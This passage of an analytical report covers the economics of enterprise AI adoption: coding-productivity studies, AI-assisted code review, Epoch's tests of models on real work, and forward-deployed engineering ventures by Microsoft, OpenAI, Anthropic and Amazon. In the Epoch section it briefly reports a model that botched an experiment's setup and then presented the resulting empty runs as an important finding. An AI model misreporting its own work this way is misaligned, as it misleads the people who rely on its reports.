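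The researchers tested their method on coding tools without AI and found no sign that developers who later adopted AI were already speeding up. The 30% may understate the gain, since a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which is much of what forward-deployed engineers work on. An internal tool that a company needs already has users waiting for it, so the lack of demand in the app stores may matter less there.

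*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such company, a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

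The company reached its target in the tenth month. Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI adoption and use raised a developer's output by 46%. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused. They found little sign that developers had gamed the measure, since the code changes got larger and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

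Reviewing became the bottleneck, as the weak-link account predicts. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. In response, the company gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but this check would miss faults that take months to show.

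So a company can widen a bottleneck if it is willing to change who does the checking, but it still has to pay for the extra output. At the company studied, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7 times, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. He and his colleagues had no data on what the added code was worth, and they regard their results as an upper bound because the company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its use. He did the work at Carnegie Mellon University and has since moved to Microsoft.

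### Old software and scattered data

AI helped much less with the same company's older code. When a developer adopted AI, output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The older code included a core that dates from 2012. Newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, the difference is hard to attribute to poor management or weak models, because the developers worked for the same company and used the same tools.

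Large companies have a lot of old software, and Palantir's engineers could spend almost a whole pilot getting permission to see the data. *Microsoft’s Frontier push aims to turn AI spending into measurable returns* (Estrada, 2026) describes the Frontier Company as a bet that linking models, workflows and a customer's own data will produce the gains that have been missing.

The work of connecting a system continues after launch. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of the companies had replaced the model inside a working AI system while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering beyond the swap, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found it almost effortless. Nadella said on the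 July earnings call that in Microsoft's own system "every model is substitutable". That may be technically true, but most of the surveyed companies that switched models still had substantial work to do.

This explanation accounts well for slow and expensive projects, but less well for the missing profit from Copilot, which can already use a company's Office documents and email. Staff in the British trials could start drafting letters with few integration problems, yet it remained unclear whether their employers gained.

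### Gains that arrive late

Companies spent heavily on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s before the investment paid off, mainly where they also reorganised work and trained people. He and colleagues see the same pattern in their results. The order to double output had little effect by itself. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and most of the remaining gain was associated with how much they had used it since.

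Time alone made little difference, however. The average gain was 32% three months after adoption, 27% after six months and 41% after nine. By nine months, heavy users were producing about three times as much, while light users had gained nothing. This suggests that practice matters more than waiting, but productive developers may also use AI more, so the researchers treat the link between accumulated use and gains as an association.

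The argument that the gains are only delayed can be used to excuse any disappointing result. One test is whether more companies profit from AI as their use of it matures. McKinsey's surveys offer little support, since the share of respondents who reported that AI contributed to profit hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, even as use spread. But a year is short compared with the decades that computers took, and many organisations had only just begun to use agents widely.

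### Mistakes that need a person to catch them

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of six leading models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's combined index of AI benchmarks.

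Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of the test in October, which had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt with no human help. Graders counted how many of the requirements for a human employee's work the result met.

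The two best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a task with a 65% score has still failed, because a person has to find and repair the other 35%. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models, which someone skimming the report could easily have believed.

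Whether an unreliable agent saves time depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking the agent's version takes 15 minutes, and the person starts again whenever that version is unusable:

expected time = 15 minutes + (share unusable × 60 minutes)

If half the results are unusable, the task takes 45 minutes on average instead of 60, which saves the company a quarter of the time. The company loses time if more than three-quarters are unusable. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the human professional 15.8% of the time on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. At that rate, the task would take about 66 minutes on average, slightly longer than without the agent. This estimate is pessimistic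 because people can often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again.

Reliability is improving quickly. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored only 2.5% when the index came out, and Anthropic has released stronger models since Fable 5. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect economic effects to grow as more tasks reach that level of reliability. Epoch's work is also harder to automate than much of what companies want from agents. The models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required judgment.

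### What embedded engineers could change

Connecting data and old software is the problem that forward-deployed engineers can most directly solve. The work differs from one company to the next, so a standard product is unlikely to do all of it. Microsoft's engineers still need the customer to give them access, because they cannot order a department to hand over its records.

Engineers can also ease bottlenecks if the customer lets them work on a whole process. At a hospital, they could connect discharge-letter drafting to the patient's record, then automate sending the letter and booking the follow-up appointment. But if the patient needs a carer at home, the engineers cannot supply one, and the bed stays occupied until someone does. Many companies have similar limits, such as a regulator's approval or a factory already at full capacity.

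They have less control over the reliability of the models, which depends mostly on the laboratories that train them. But they can choose narrower tasks, test an agent on past cases and send doubtful cases to a person. Epoch's results suggest that this would help, because the models did better on well-defined tasks. However, a project designed around constant human checking will save less time.

Engineers can reduce the delay by building a system faster and showing employees how to use it. The light users in He and colleagues' study had the same tools as everyone else and gained nothing from them, so getting people to use a system may matter as much as building it. Changing people's jobs takes longer and requires their managers' involvement, so engineers who stay only a few months may leave before it happens.

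Executives, not engineers, decide what a company does with the time AI saves. They can turn that time into profit by leaving vacancies unfilled, ending an outsourcing contract or pursuing more customers, but some will reasonably prefer to give overworked staff a lighter workload. They can make that choice before a project starts by naming the cost that should fall or the income that should rise, though Microsoft collects its consumption fees even if they don't.

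## Microsoft's trial of embedded engineers, 2025 to mid-2026

In April 2025 Microsoft introduced the term "frontier firm" for the kind of company it wanted its customers to become. Microsoft's *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (2025) describes an organisation that buys AI on demand, mixes people and agents in its teams, and expects each employee to be an "agent boss" who builds agents and hands work to them. Petri's *Microsoft’s Work Trend Index Highlights How AI Agents Are Reshaping the Future* lists three stages in becoming a frontier firm. Employees first use AI for their own tasks, then agents join their teams and work under human direction, and finally agents run whole business processes. Microsoft predicted that every organisation would be on this path within two to five years.

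The evidence for the idea came from a large global survey, along with data from Microsoft 365 and LinkedIn. Microsoft found that 71% of workers at frontier firms said their company was thriving, compared with 37% of workers worldwide, but thriving companies may have had more to spend on AI. Microsoft also reported that 46% of leaders said their organisations were using agents to fully automate some work. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, only 27% of large organisations were scaling agents. The questions were different, and leaders could answer yes in Microsoft's survey if their organisation had automated just one process.

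Redmond Channel Partner (2025) reports that Microsoft made frontier firms a theme of its fiscal year 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026) and reorganised its sales around AI business software, cloud and AI platforms, and security.

Microsoft still earned little from agents. In *Microsoft plans aggressive maneuvers to gain an edge*, Gumpert (2025) quotes a Microsoft representative who put revenue from Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, at $18 million for the last quarter of fiscal 2025. That was less than 0.03% of Microsoft's average quarterly revenue that year. To increase that revenue, Microsoft planned a library of ready-made agents and a corps of forward-deployed engineers. The engineers would spend between four weeks and ninety days with a customer and complete up to five agents agreed on with the customer. Gumpert writes that AI vendors commonly offered free engineers to win sales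 and that Microsoft was about to do the same.

Meanwhile, Microsoft laid off an estimated 9,000 people in mid-2025, many of them in sales. Windows Central, citing Business Insider, reported that the company intended to replace the salespeople with more technical ones, often called solution engineers inside Microsoft. Their job was to present products better, whereas the forward-deployed engineers would build something the customer could use.

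### Althoff's appointment and Frontier Transformation

On 1 October 2025 Satya Nadella made Judson Althoff chief executive of the commercial business. Althoff had joined Microsoft from Oracle almost 13 years earlier and had led its global sales organisation for nine years. *Know Your Microsoft Execs* (Foley, 2025) puts the commercial business at about $220 billion of Microsoft's $282 billion in revenue in fiscal 2025, or 78%.

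The promotion put Althoff in charge of operations and gave him joint control of marketing with Nadella. He would also lead a new team of executives from engineering, sales, marketing, operations and finance. In *Accelerating our commercial growth*, Nadella (2025) told employees that moving operations under Althoff would help Microsoft match its delivery and support more closely to customers' needs. The change would also free Nadella and the engineering leaders to concentrate on data centres, AI research and products.

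Althoff then reorganised the people who work with customers after a sale. According to a summary of Business Insider's *Microsoft's new commercial CEO is making changes to his top ranks*, he put Industry Solutions Delivery (the consulting arm), customer success and support under one executive, Mala Anand. These groups included much of the staff for a larger embedded engineering unit.

Microsoft introduced Frontier Transformation, its name for rebuilding a company's work around AI, at its Ignite conference in November 2025. Althoff contrasted it with "AI Transformation", Microsoft's earlier slogan, which he said had centred on efficiency and productivity. The new aim was to change the business as a whole and give people more room for creative work. Technology Record's *Microsoft sets a new IQ standard for organisations at Ignite* lists three traits that Althoff said successful frontier firms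 share:

- They put AI into the tools people already use.
- They let every employee create things with AI.
- They can govern and manage the AI they deploy.

These traits closely match what Microsoft sells. In a later post, Microsoft linked the first two to Copilot, agents and a new set of tools that supply agents with a company's data. It linked the third to Agent 365, its product for monitoring and controlling agents. Neither the slogan nor the traits include a financial test, so a company could have all three traits without earning anything from AI.

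Ignite also brought a concrete offer called Agent Factory. Belikoff (2025), in *Introducing Microsoft Agent Factory*, describes a programme with three parts, which customers could take together or separately:

- A prepaid plan for one year, which covers both Copilot Studio and Microsoft Foundry. The customer buys units in advance, and $100 of use at retail prices consumes 100 units.
- Training for the customer's staff.
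- Forward-deployed engineers, for "eligible organizations" only.

The engineers would work with the customer's team and aim to deliver systems ready for everyday use within weeks. Customers would keep control of their data, intellectual property and any improvements made during the project. They could also give feedback directly to Microsoft's product engineers, much as Palantir's field engineers passed problems back to headquarters.

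### Where the engineers worked

Microsoft had more than one team of forward-deployed engineers in 2025 and early 2026. The oldest was Industry Solutions Engineering (ISE), which had run the company's forward-deployed engineering "for over a decade", according to a 2026 Microsoft job advertisement, *Multidisciplinary Manager (Data Science)*. ISE's small teams combined software engineers, data scientists and technical programme managers. A 2024 Microsoft advertisement describes much the same work, with ISE's engineers writing code alongside the customer's engineers and producing software that other customers could reuse.

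Microsoft treats ISE and Industry Solutions Delivery as separate groups in its job advertisements. It describes Industry Solutions Delivery as an organisation of more than 6,000 sellers, industry specialists, engineers and consultants. The Frontier Company later started with about the same number of people, but they were not necessarily the same people, since Microsoft said the new unit drew on several existing teams.

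Other engineers with the new title worked elsewhere in Microsoft. Microsoft's *Senior Forward Deployed Engineer* describes a team in Microsoft 365 engineering that helped customers and partners adopt Copilot, mainly by solving technical problems and checking their designs. Customer Experience and Success, the division responsible for consulting, customer success and support, had its own forward-deployed projects. It advertised for a solutions architect to agree each project's scope with the customer and get the engineers started quickly.

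That architect's performance measures give the best view of how Microsoft judged this work. Microsoft lists four:

- The time it takes to agree what the project will cover.
- The time it takes to sign the contract and begin.
- The time it takes to deliver a first working version.
- The customer's rating of the quality of the work, from 1 to 5.

None of them measures whether the customer made or saved money, which is understandable because the architect's main task was to get projects moving. A fast start probably helps, but a team could do well on all four with a system that hardly anyone used a year later. The architect also had to find customer success stories for uses including "earnings and executive narratives", so the customers Microsoft's executives mention in public are likely to be among its best cases.

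Microsoft described the customers it wanted only in general terms. Belikoff says only that organisations eligible for Agent Factory's engineers had to be ready to solve "significant technology problems" quickly. The 2024 advertisement for ISE refers to Microsoft's "largest customers", and the one for Industry Solutions Delivery to its "most strategic customers". Microsoft's page about ISE, *Who We Are*, includes start-ups as well as large enterprises among the team's customers. Microsoft's account teams, which manage sales to particular customers, helped define the projects, so a customer's value to Microsoft probably influenced who got engineers.

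Customers who were large, keen and important to Microsoft would have had more money, more senior support and more attention from Microsoft's product teams than most. A project that succeeded in the trial might therefore still fail at a typical company.

### 330 projects for 164 customers

On the earnings call of 29 July 2026, Nadella told investors that Microsoft had tested the Frontier Company's model "over the past year", completing more than 330 projects for 164 customers, or about two each. Microsoft also reported 100,000 customers for Foundry, so at most about one in 600 Foundry customers took part in the trial.

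The figures show that Microsoft could run many such projects at once. They don't show how well the projects turned out, because Nadella did not say:

- how many systems the customers put into full use, and how many they were still using months later;
- how many projects Microsoft started but did not complete;
- how many engineers each project took, what it cost and who paid;
- what the customers earned or saved.

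He did not define a project either. Under the plan Gumpert describes, the engineers could build up to five agents in one visit. If each agent counted as a project, the 330 projects might have come from fewer than 100 visits. If each visit counted as one project, the engineers could have built more than 1,600 agents.

Customers had an average of two projects, but the number may have varied widely. If 100 customers had one project each, the other 64 had an average of 3.6. Nadella's totals also don't show whether customers paid for their second projects or when they agreed to them. A second project is good evidence that the work was useful if the customer asked and paid for it after seeing the results of the first, but very little evidence if the customer agreed to two free projects at the start.

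Palantir's 2020 prospectus gave investors much better information, including the profit or loss on each group of customers. Equivalent figures from Microsoft would show whether customers in the trial went on to spend enough on its products to cover the cost of the engineers. They would not show the customers' own returns, because a customer can spend more on AI without earning more from it.

Nadella named two projects, at the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the London Stock Exchange Group. The trial's length is uncertain. ISE had been doing this kind of work for years, so Microsoft may have counted some projects it would have done anyway under another name.

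### The practice with Accenture

Microsoft's own engineers could serve only a small share of its customers, so it also worked with consulting firms. In March 2026 Accenture announced a forward-deployed engineering practice with Microsoft, in which the two companies would bring together "thousands of AI-skilled engineers". Microsoft would provide the platform and the new technology, while Accenture would redesign clients' processes, help their staff adapt and handle installation around the world.

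Accenture did not say how many of the engineers would come from each company, how much either would invest or what clients would pay. It had more than 85,000 AI and data professionals to draw on at the time, according to CIO Dive. Julie Sweet, its chief executive, told investors that the model creates value by solving problems nobody has solved before, which requires knowledge of both the client's business and the technology.

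The boldest promise was to take AI "from idea to production in days, not months". Microsoft had promised weeks with Agent Factory, and large companies in MIT NANDA's study took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use. A few days may be enough for a simple agent that uses data the client has already organised, but is much less plausible for an agent that works across several old systems.

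In the same week, Accenture also set up a business group with Databricks, whose data tools compete with Microsoft's Fabric. More than 25,000 professionals trained on Databricks supported the group. Accenture could therefore advise clients on either company's products, although a team from its joint practice with Microsoft would have an obvious reason to recommend Microsoft's.

### The five-year alliance with EY

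On 21 May 2026, EY announced that it and Microsoft would jointly invest more than $1 billion over five years under their agreement (EY, 2026). EY's consultants and industry specialists would work in the same teams as Microsoft's forward-deployed engineers. The first projects would be in finance, tax, risk, human resources and supply chains, for clients in five industry groups, including financial services, government and health care.

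Microsoft's engineers would bring a method the company calls Hypervelocity Engineering, in which small teams use AI throughout development and reuse code from earlier projects. In TM Forum's *How CSPs can leverage AI’s promise of everything, all at once, everywhere*, Robin Cole, a vice president of engineering at Microsoft, says that teams get results faster this way without neglecting basics such as security.

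EY did not disclose how the two companies would divide the investment. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year. If an engineer or consultant costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for about 800 people, compared with EY's workforce of more than 400,000. Some of the money will go elsewhere. Paul Clark, who leads EY's alliance with Microsoft, said it would support pioneering client projects and help build new skills, according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft, EY to spend $1 billion on helping customers buy agentic AI*. Clients would get access to these resources based on their needs, which suggests that EY and Microsoft will pay part of the cost of some early projects.

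Clark also said that EY was developing its own forward-deployed engineers with training from Microsoft. If that works, EY will need fewer of Microsoft's engineers over time, and Microsoft's products will reach more clients without Microsoft having to add staff at the same rate.

The promised benefits were less specific than the investment. Errol Gardner, EY's head of consulting, said in Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft and EY to Spend $1 Billion to Help Clients Adopt AI* (2026) that the purpose was to turn pilots into large projects, which is when clients can "really receive a return on investment". EY promised shared governance, "aligned commercial models" and accountability on both sides. It did not explain whether clients would pay for time, a finished system or results, or what would happen if a project failed.

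EY offered its own experience as evidence and called itself "Client Zero". It reported a 15% rise in productivity after giving Copilot to 150,000 people, and said it had put the gain into client work and learning. It did not say how it measured the 15% or whether the extra client work brought in more revenue. EY also said that agents and other Microsoft tools had cut operating costs in its finance department by more than 37%. That is closer to a financial return than the productivity figure, but EY gave neither the starting cost nor the price of the new system.

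EY is also one of Microsoft's largest customers for AI. Nadella said in July 2026 that it had deployed E7, the $99 Microsoft 365 bundle, to 400,000 employees, and called this the product's largest win to date. The list price would come to:

400,000 users × $99 × 12 months = about $475 million a year

EY almost certainly pays less than that, and part of the sum replaces what it already paid for Microsoft licences. Still, Microsoft could plausibly collect more from EY each year than the $200 million the two plan to invest together in helping other companies adopt AI.

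## Deployment businesses started by OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, May and June 2026

While Microsoft was signing up Accenture and EY, three other companies were preparing businesses like the Frontier Company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its venture on 4 May 2026. OpenAI followed on 11 May and Amazon on 30 June, two days before Microsoft. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* (2026) puts the four companies' commitments at roughly $9 billion. That total combines different kinds of spending. OpenAI's share includes money for buying other firms, and Amazon's includes cash and credits as well as engineers' pay.

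### The OpenAI Deployment Company

The OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, is a separate company that OpenAI majority-owns and controls. OpenAI (2026) says DeployCo started with more than $4 billion and 19 partners. TPG, a private equity firm, leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. The consulting firms Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey also invested.

DeployCo's projects begin with a study of where AI could be most valuable to the customer. Its engineers and the customer's managers and staff then choose a few processes to work on. The engineers build and test the systems inside the organisation, connecting OpenAI's models to the customer's data, software and controls.

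OpenAI says its partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, which are possible customers for DeployCo. A private equity firm that has invested in DeployCo can encourage the companies it owns to hire DeployCo's engineers. These contracts are weaker evidence of demand than contracts with unconnected companies, because the same investor has a stake in both the buyer and the seller.

If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, $4 billion would pay 1,600 of them for ten years. OpenAI plans to use some of the money to buy firms that already employ such engineers. The first was Tomoro, which brought about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* describes Tomoro as a London consulting firm formed in 2023, with clients including Mattel, Red Bull and Tesco. In July DeployCo agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope,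 on undisclosed terms. The deal took DeployCo's engineering staff into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

DeployCo was still choosing its first customers that month and planned to favour companies that had worked with OpenAI for a long time, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese report on a Wall Street Journal article. DeployCo's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, had led OpenAI's team of more than 100 forward-deployed engineers, some of whom would join DeployCo on loan.

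The best result in the report came from OpenAI's in-house team. The Spanish bank BBVA, an investor in DeployCo, had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer proposed a different design, in which some agents check the work of others. The tool's accuracy rose from just under 60% to 80%, so it still got one answer in five wrong, about half as many as before. The figures don't show whether the bank lent more profitably.

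OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, partly because demand for its business products picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. DeployCo could have contributed very little to that growth because it was still choosing customers when the quarter began.

### Anthropic's venture, now called Ode

Anthropic founded its venture with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a standalone entity whose team includes some Anthropic engineers. Anthropic gave no sum in the announcement, but Millward (2026), in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*, reports a financial commitment of $1.5 billion.

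The venture is for mid-sized companies. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) mentions community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems that lack the staff to build AI systems themselves. In its example, engineers work with the clinicians and IT staff of a group of medical practices to build tools for the paperwork that takes up hours of the clinicians' day, such as medical coding and requests for insurers' approval.

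Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* that the venture put Anthropic in direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms. Under Anthropic's plan, however, Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and other consulting firms continue to lead projects that bring Claude to the largest companies.

On 15 July the venture took the name Ode with Anthropic. Hellman & Friedman (2026) say its core is Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May, whose founders Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel became Ode's chief executive and chief technology officer. In August Ode bought another AI services firm, Casper Studios. Ode can use other companies' models if a client needs them, according to MarketScale.

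The fullest account of Ode's business appeared in The Information in November 2026. The details here come from a summary of it, Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), a French article written by AI, so they need some caution. Ode had several dozen clients, and its investors owned about half of them. Many of the clients were in software and business services, whereas Anthropic's announcement mentioned community banks and health systems.

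Most clients paid a fixed fee and owned the software Ode built. They could keep using it or resell it without paying royalties. Anthropic's own engineering team prefers to keep ownership of what it builds and license it to the customer, and some companies have refused those terms.

Ode wants more clients to pay according to results, but fewer than 10% did. The two sides first have to agree on what to measure, the starting level and the target. Ode therefore negotiates bonuses after signing the contract, once an initial phase has produced some data. Blackstone's staff favour bonuses tied to a particular division's operating profit, yet all of Blackstone's companies on Ode's client list paid fixed fees. Hyde, a smaller competitor, ties nearly half of its contract revenue to results, such as targets for car sales.

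Le Fil IA also gives one result. LogicGate, which sells software for managing risk and compliance, paid a few million dollars for an agent that helps set up new customers. Setting up a customer used to take 120 days and now takes 90 or fewer. Suppose that LogicGate paid $3 million and that customers start paying when the setup ends:

- Extra revenue per new customer: 30 ÷ 365 = about 8% of a year's subscription, received once.
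- New subscriptions needed to bring in $3 million: $3 million ÷ 0.082 = about $37 million a year.

If customers start paying when they sign, LogicGate gains no revenue from faster setup, though it may save on staff. It also planned to sell the agent to other companies, which it can do only because it owns the software. Those sales could be worth more than the faster setup.

### Amazon's unit and its three kinds of team

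Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business and the largest cloud provider, has its own forward-deployed engineering organisation. The Next Web's *AWS is spending $1bn to put its engineers inside customers’ offices* (2026) reports that Amazon is paying for all of it. Francessca Vasquez, the AWS vice president who runs the unit, told Channel Dive that it absorbed the Generative AI Innovation Center, which had built AI systems with customers for three years. Amazon, like Microsoft, therefore formed its unit partly by reorganising existing staff.

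Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026) reports an initial staff of hundreds of engineers. Quartz (2026) reports a total workforce in the thousands, including new hires and people from elsewhere in Amazon, which had cut more than 30,000 corporate jobs since the previous October. Customers normally get a team of five or six engineers for about 45 days.

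AWS charges a fixed price for an agreed outcome rather than by the hour, so the customer does not pay more if the work takes longer than planned. The customer still bears the risk that the system will earn or save little, unless the price also depends on those results.

Amazon names Southwest Airlines, Cox Automotive, Ricoh, the Allen Institute, the NBA and the NFL as customers. AWS engineers helped the NFL launch two products for fans, NFL Fantasy AI and NFL IQ, within weeks. The league's chief information officer said fan engagement was "measurable from day one" but gave no figures.

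Amazon's promised timetable has become less ambitious. In June it said the unit would cut projects "from months to days". By November it expected its own engineers and its partners to put systems into everyday use in 45 to 90 days, according to *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production* (Haranas, 2026). A manager at World Wide Technology, a large AWS partner, thought this was possible because customers would have chosen their model and where to run it before the engineers arrived. The 45 to 90 days would therefore exclude the time spent on some of the slower decisions.

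AWS has three ways of staffing a project:

- AWS's engineers work alone with the customer's staff.
- AWS's engineers and a partner's form a mixed team.
- A partner leads, using engineers who hold an AWS credential.

The first two arrangements were normal at launch. Vasquez said then that she could imagine partners leading projects but did not think customers were "fully there yet". AWS has since begun partner-led projects, as Pinapala announced in *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*. At the end of November it added a qualification for partners, which requires a dedicated engineering practice, past AWS projects and a repeatable way of working. Firms that qualify can get AWS funding and referrals. The $1 billion covers all three arrangements.

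Customers keep the finished systems, the documentation and the instructions for running them. They also keep a "knowledge graph", a map of their data that shows agents how, for example, a customer, an order and a delivery are related. The graph is stored in the customer's own AWS account. Customers would still have it if the engineers left, but to switch to Microsoft they would have to move it and rebuild whatever depends on AWS.

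In partner-led projects, the partner permanently owns what AWS calls a reusable harness, which includes descriptions of how an industry's data fits together, tests for agents, and connections to other software. A partner that has built a harness for one insurer can start the next insurer's project with much of the work done. That should make later projects cheaper, but the first insurer may object to paying for a design that helps its competitors. Amazon promises that customers will keep control of their data, but that would not stop a partner from reusing general lessons.

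*Forward-deployed engineering scales physical AI* (Stevens, 2026) reports that by December 2026 AWS's engineers were also working in customers' laboratories on physical AI, which controls machines such as robots. Julia White, AWS's head of marketing, said customers had gained little over the previous year from adding agents to their existing processes, and advised them to redesign those processes from scratch (Millward, 2026, *AWS re:Invent 2026*). Her advice fits the evidence on bottlenecks, but it also gives customers a reason to buy a larger project.

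### Salesforce and Google

In March 2026, before the others acted, the customer-records software company Salesforce promised to fund a team of 1,000 AI deployment specialists, according to Channel Dive.

Google's closest equivalent is a $750 million programme for the firms that sell and install its cloud products. As part of the programme, Google sends its own forward-deployed engineers to customers, and it has promised to hire more. Because much of the money supports those firms, the sum is not directly comparable with Amazon's or Microsoft's.

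### How the ventures compare with Microsoft's

| | DeployCo | Ode | AWS unit | Frontier Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Company under OpenAI's majority ownership | Standalone company | Part of AWS | Part of Microsoft |
| Money and source | More than $4 billion from investment and consulting firms | $1.5 billion, including money from Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman | $1 billion from Amazon | $2.5 billion from Microsoft |
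| Staff | Hundreds of engineers in July 2026 | Teams from Fractional AI and Casper Studios, plus Anthropic engineers | Hundreds at first, thousands in total | About 6,000 engineers and industry specialists |
| Target customers | Organisations with complex problems, starting with long-standing OpenAI customers | Mid-sized companies | Companies past the trial stage, especially in finance, government and other regulated fields | Large companies |
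| Choice of models | OpenAI's | Mainly Claude; others if needed | Several makers' | Several makers' |
| Consulting firms | Three are investors; others work alongside | Serve the largest companies separately | Join mixed teams or lead projects | Help reach more customers |

Microsoft and Amazon offer a wider choice of models because they earn money from the computing no matter which model a customer picks. AWS customers can use Anthropic's or OpenAI's models through Bedrock, its equivalent of Microsoft Foundry. A DeployCo customer gets engineers who know OpenAI's models very well but have little reason to recommend Claude.

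Microsoft started with the largest disclosed staff. Comparing how many people have the right skills is harder, because companies use the title "forward-deployed engineer" (FDE) loosely. Ray Wang, head of Constellation Research, complained of "fake FDEs" who are really sales consultants. He says real ones help build the product while solving the customer's problem.

Consulting firms have avoided committing to one supplier. Capgemini invested in DeployCo and is also a Frontier Company partner, while Accenture and PwC work with both Anthropic and Microsoft.

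### Why four companies did this at once

The four announcements came within nine weeks, probably because the companies had all seen that many of their customers had tried AI without putting it to much use. The companies probably did not rush to copy one another, since OpenAI could hardly have found 19 partners and agreed to buy Tomoro in the week after Anthropic's announcement.

The companies may have started these businesses because they need customers for computing they have already paid for or promised to buy. 赵 writes that OpenAI depends on sales to businesses to support its heavy spending on infrastructure. Amazon seems to need extra demand less. Its cloud revenue grew 37% in the second quarter of 2026, which ended on the day it announced the new unit, according to CRN's *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners’ ‘Clear’ Path Ahead*. Growth reached 39% in the next quarter.

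But some of Amazon's future demand comes from the AI laboratories. Amazon (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to using about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium AI chips from 2027, and that Anthropic will secure up to five gigawatts. The laboratories can pay for this much computing only if their own customers use a great deal of AI or investors keep covering the difference. The explanation therefore fits OpenAI and Anthropic best, and applies to Amazon mainly because they are its customers.

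Another explanation is that the leading models have become so similar that suppliers must compete on how well they install them. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) presents Ode as a bet that the next fortune in AI will come from deployment rather than better models. VentureBeat's survey found that many companies switch models, but a supplier is harder to replace when its staff built the surrounding system.

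Fournier gives a different reason, that the gap between what models can do and what people use them for has never been wider. That could be true even if one model were far ahead of the rest. BBVA's experience supports it, since the bank's tool improved after a change in design. These companies are also still interested in computing power. Forrester points out that none of the $9 billion went into a better model, but that sum is only about 4% of the $220 billion that Amazon alone plans to spend in 2026, mostly on data centres and equipment.

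The services market is also large. Omdia, a research firm with the same owner as Channel Dive, expects more than $1 trillion to pass through systems integrators in 2026. Much of that is unrelated to AI, but 1% would be $10 billion, as much as OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. If each engineer brought in $500,000 a year, earning $10 billion in a year would take 20,000 engineers, more than three times the Frontier Company's staff. Le Fil IA calls the shortage of engineers the main obstacle, and Anthropic has announced a $100 million programme to train 10,000 engineers at its customers and partners by the end of 2027.

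Services are also less profitable than software, as Accenture's and Palantir's margins suggest. Amazon and Microsoft probably stand to earn less from engineers' fees than from the years of computing and software use that can follow a successful project. Ode's investors have more to gain from fees, and also from higher profits at the companies they own.

Customers may not need these engineers for long. According to Forrester, Uber sent 30 of its own engineers to work in its finance, legal and human resources departments, usually for two weeks at a time. Reports on the company's financial pace, which had taken two days, then took ten minutes. But Uber already employed engineers who were good with AI, while a regional hospital group or a mid-sized manufacturer would usually have to hire such engineers first.

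## What Microsoft launched in July 2026: money, staff, structure and partners

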